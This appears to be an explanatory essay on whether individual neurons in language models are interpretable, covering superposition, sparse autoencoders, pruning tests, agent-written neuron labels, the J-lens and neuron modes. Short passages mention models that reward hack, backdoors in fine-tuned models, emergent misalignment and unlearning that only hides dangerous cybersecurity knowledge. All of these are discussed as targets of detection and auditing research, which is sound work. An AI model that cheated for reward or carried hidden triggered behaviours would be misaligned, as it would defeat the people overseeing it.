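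Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1, the image classifier in *Zoom In*, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had a neuron for each kind. Under superposition, one would instead expect a network that is short of neurons to combine unrelated things in one neuron.

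*Zoom In* also described a car detector that seemed to spread into several dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

The essay's alternative explanation for messy neurons is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron picks up related meanings one after another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might call it mixed, although each step makes sense.

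Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Looking at the signs separately is reasonable for gated neurons, since the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B made sense only after Gerstner and Schütze analyzed it in a similar way. By comparison, OpenAI counted about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons as interpretable in 2023, using its most generous measure.

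The two figures come from different tests, so the gap between them overstates the change. The 90% comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Bricken and colleagues, whose median neuron scored 0 out of 14, deliberately sampled both weak and strong activations.

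The evidence from InceptionV1 is stronger because changing only the architecture shows that the messy neurons weren't an unavoidable result of having too few neurons, but InceptionV1 is an image model. In small language models, Bricken's team had found that neurons kept several meanings even when the training method prevented superposition. This may matter less in a large model, but it means that getting rid of superposition doesn't guarantee readable neurons.

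Superposition may also occur in one part of a model and not in another. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but thinks that having it in the neurons too would create too much interference. One method of dividing a model's weights into separate components also yielded fewer working components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. Linsefors's view is compatible with the toy models of superposition, which compressed features into a layer with no nonlinearity. If it is right, researchers could read the MLP blocks through neurons but would still need something like an autoencoder for the residual stream.

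According to Africa's (2026) summary in *David Africa's Shortform*, Cammarata also found that sparse autoencoders mostly recover copies of existing neurons. This conflicts with earlier results. In Nanda's one-layer model, single neurons could account for only 4% of latents, and in Claude 3 Sonnet, 82% of latents had no closely matching neuron in any earlier layer. Newer models might be different, which could be checked fairly easily by repeating the same measurements on Qwen3-32B.

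### How many neurons does a prediction need?

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, published more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

The team calls the effect modest, but small changes in loss can matter. Early studies of scaling found that loss falls with roughly the 0.05th power of training compute. By that rule, a rise of 2.9% is what one would expect from training the model with about 44% less compute. Autoencoders have done worse, though. OpenAI's reconstructions of a single layer left GPT-4 equivalent to a model trained with 10% of the compute, which by the same rule is a rise of about 12%. (This comparison is loose, because the autoencoder had to rebuild everything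 in the residual stream, while Tigges and colleagues left the stream and the attention blocks alone.)

Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This matters for labelling because most labels describe strong activations and fit weak ones badly. If weak activations contribute little, these labels may cover most of what a neuron does.

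Other models seem to depend on more of their neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning every token passes through the whole of each MLP block. The table shows the results for the four dense families.

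| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. That is roughly 4,600 neurons in each of the largest model's 62 layers. Labels that cover only the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range would miss much of this activity.

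The model in the Goodfire study also looks less sparse if you count all of its active neurons. Each layer has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With the shared experts' neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

Routing may also make the neurons inside experts look more selective than they are. Their strongest activations fall on unusually few distinct tokens, but the router has already sorted the text by sending each expert only some of the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from k-means, a standard method for grouping similar vectors. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the selectivity in those models seems to come from the sorting. This may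 not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check there.

Two hundred neurons are enough for Llama's grammar, while the largest Gemma needs 286,000 per token, partly because the grammar test only has to identify neurons that affect one choice between two words. The other test has to preserve the model's predictions in general. Its pruning rule also keeps the largest activations, whether or not they matter for the next word, so a method like RelP would probably find smaller sets. It is harder to explain why the number rises with model size in the same way. The rise shows that a full account of one prediction involves more neurons in larger models, even if each neuron is readable. Autoencoders have a similar problem, since larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries for the same reconstruction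 error.

### Do agents solve the labour problem?

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron in their evaluation and write a description of it. A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

In a more demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a model had predicted, token by token, from the neuron's description. Where the neuron fires strongly, the predicted activations undid 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions also let a model write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

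These results are impressive, and the last two are harder to achieve with a vague label. The 95% figure is less informative because random text is an easy comparison, and a label that is too broad would still score well, as with EleutherAI's "stop" latent. A harder test would use passages that seem to fit the label but don't activate the neuron.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies that researchers want to understand models mainly to predict their behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing neuron descriptions on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on strange tokens known to disrupt models, and on jailbreaks. It also proposes that researchers should learn more about what the model will do from an explanation than from the prompt. Tests on ordinary text can't show whether the neuron descriptions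 meet that standard.

The number of neurons is probably no longer the main obstacle for a company with a large budget. If the experiments cost a dollar per neuron, which is only a guess, covering every neuron would cost $6.7 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model and $254 million for Kimi K3. The simpler method that Choi and colleagues used costs 4.6 cents per neuron, which would come to about $310,000 for the Llama model and $12 million for Kimi K3. A dictionary can be more expensive to label than the model's neurons, and someone has to train it first.

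But a person still can't read an explanation with thousands of neurons, and good labels for each neuron don't show how the neurons work together. Arora and colleagues name grouping the neurons in a circuit as one of the main unsolved problems, and have since built a pipeline that automates much of it. Agents have shifted the work from reading individual neurons to summarising what many of them do together, and there is less evidence that agents can summarise reliably.

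Commercial interest is another reason to want independent tests. Tigges, Cammarata and their co-authors work for Goodfire, which sells an interpretability product called Silico and benefits if customers believe that models are readable. This doesn't make the results wrong, and inneratom-ai's criticism depends partly on details the company published. Goodfire doesn't rely on neurons for everything. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes trained probes for detecting reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score.

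### Reading a neuron by its output

A neuron that fires on unrelated text may still have the same effect each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that raises the probability of "John", both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. A list of the passages that activate it would look mixed, and an automatic description of those passages doesn't mention John.

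Shone, an Anthropic fellow, and Dunlap, also at Anthropic, therefore interpret neurons by what they add to the residual stream. The older method multiplies a neuron's output vector by the matrix that produces the final token scores, as Quirke's team did for the German neuron. This ignores what later layers do to the vector, so it works best for neurons near the end of a model.

The J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, takes the later layers into account. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026, in a paper by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, the idea is to nudge the residual stream at some layer $\ell$ and record how the final layer moves in response. A matrix of gradients, called the Jacobian, gives the response to every possible small nudge. Averaging it over many positions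 and prompts gives one matrix for the layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial r^{(\text{final})}}{\partial r^{(\ell)}}\right], \qquad \text{token scores} = W_U\,J_\ell\,v,$$

where $v$ is the neuron's output vector and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the final matrix takes the score for "Paul" from the first entry and the score for "John" from the second. A neuron adds $v = (1, 0)$ early in the model. The older method would score "Paul" at 1 and "John" at 0. But if later layers usually turn this vector into $(0.2, 1.5)$, the J-lens scores "Paul" at 0.2 and "John" at 1.5, which better describes the neuron's usual effect.

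With this tool, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This tests superposition fairly directly, because a neuron has only one output vector. If it stored both "cat" and "car", it would add both whenever it fired, and later layers would have to determine which one applied to the input.

Despite this result, the neuron could still fire in many unrelated situations. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several standards for having a single meaning, including firing on similar inputs, having a short description and playing one causal role, and notes that a unit can meet one standard and fail another. The "John" neuron has a single effect, but someone who sees only that it is active can't tell whether the text is about passwords or the Bible.

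The J-lens also misses a lot, because it finds only concepts that the model is ready to put into words. Viswanath quotes Anthropic's estimate that it covers less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. In Viswanath's experiment on a Llama model, the part of a concept's direction that the J-lens doesn't cover still affected the model's behaviour. A neuron could therefore pass the test even if it added one concept that the J-lens can read and another that it can't.

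Noise is a smaller problem. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, which distort the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group and combines the matrices in a way that mostly discards the noisy groups. It recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

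Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers to test whether the same output means different things in different layers. The meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. This would make it easier to follow a computation through a model, since researchers could use one vocabulary for many layers instead of matching latents between separate dictionaries.

Facts turned out to be spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had thought, and making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread out and still be readable. This is a more hopeful version of the finding by Huang's team that changing one neuron never changed an answer in the expected way.

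### Neurons as detectors and controls

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether readable neurons are useful in practice on the kinds of task where autoencoders had disappointed. A Claude agent or a simple search chose the neurons using the passages that activate them, their automatically generated descriptions and their J-lens results. This required no labelled examples or training.

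The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The result for autoencoders was similar. Neurons are more attractive when there are no labelled examples, or when the researcher wants a quick first version of a detector.

Neurons did better at steering, where they were about as good as trained methods. A neuron's output vector suits steering because the model itself adds that direction to the stream. But a direction may not have one fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Two other vectors each steered towards a different task, and their sum steered towards a third, unrelated task. These results show that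 a label tested at one strength may be wrong at another, for neurons and latents alike. However, Hewitt looked for these vectors deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary neurons behave this way.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models from the weights. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Matching neurons is simple because further training keeps them in the same positions, while a dictionary trained on one version may fit the other badly. The hidden behaviours included backdoors, which are triggered by a particular input, and the emergent misalignment that OpenAI studied with its persona latent.

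They used the same approach on models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and looking at the neurons helped to show how. This matters to anyone who might rely on such a method, because somebody could recover the hidden knowledge later.

### Are modes features under another name?

Some neurons do have several uses, so Tigges and colleagues divide each neuron's activity into modes. For each context, they trace which earlier neurons make the neuron fire and which later neurons use its output. They then group the contexts in which these circuits are similar, and each group is a mode. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. An exception is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, perhaps because the words have similar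 endings.

Separating a neuron's modes looks a little like bringing features back. If a neuron has two modes, its activation alone doesn't show whether the text is about Colorado or a tornado, so the meaningful unit is the neuron together with its mode. Identifying the mode requires information from other neurons, and an autoencoder was supposed to find combinations of neurons that pick out one meaning.

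The number of modes also depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. Colorado's cities and mountains might be separate modes under a strict rule but a single mode under a loose one. Autoencoders have the same difficulty with feature splitting. Cammarata thinks that it matters little where one draws these lines, and that why things share a neuron matters more. That is fair for a scientist studying one neuron, but whether 90% of neurons have one job depends on where the lines are drawn.

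Researchers have to combine neurons as well as split them. Arora's circuit for the Dallas question used four neurons for "say a capital" and two for "Texas", and the experiment steered each group as a whole. After splitting neurons into modes and merging the related ones into groups, researchers may end up with something close to a list of latents.

If researchers group neurons badly, the model is unchanged and they can go back to the neurons and try again, whereas a bad dictionary leaves part of the activation unexplained and may use latents that depend on the random seed. But dividing the strong activations of single neurons into modes will miss anything the model represents only as a faint pattern over many neurons that each mainly do something else. An autoencoder has a chance of finding such a pattern.

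### The missing comparisons

Arora's grammar test is the clearest direct comparison between neurons and latents so far, but it measures only how small a circuit can be. In the best direct comparison of readability so far, Paulo and colleagues labelled both with the same method, and the labels for latents were clearly more accurate. Those tests included weak activations, and the labels were not written by agents. To find out whether neurons are now as readable as latents, researchers would need to have the same agents describe the neurons and latents of one model, then score both sets of descriptions on the same passages, including difficult ones that don't activate the neuron or latent being described.

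Oikarinen (2026) notes in *Beyond Top Activations* that the methods for checking what makes a neuron fire don't carry over to checking what it does to the model's output, so descriptions of outputs need a separate test. The intervention score that Paulo's team designed for latents might be a starting point, since one can add a neuron's output vector in the same way.

The counts of active units also aren't comparable yet. Transcoders with 100 active latents in each of Gemma 3 27B's 62 layers would use 6,200 latents per token, far fewer than 286,000 neurons. But replacing every MLP block with a transcoder would also raise the loss, possibly by much more than 2.9%. A fair test would compare the number of active units at the same rise in loss. A rerun of the grammar test should also include transcoders. Arora and colleagues point out that Anthropic's paper on tracing circuits with cross-layer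 transcoders doesn't report how well the same tracing method works on neurons instead of latents. The paper reports only a version that selects neurons by how strongly they activate.

For rare concepts, someone could repeat the search for London boroughs with the neurons and latents of an open model. The 56 models of *AuditBench*, on which the autoencoder helped little, would be a good test of whether an agent with access to neurons does better.

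The next result may come from inneratom-ai, which plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's figure of 90%.
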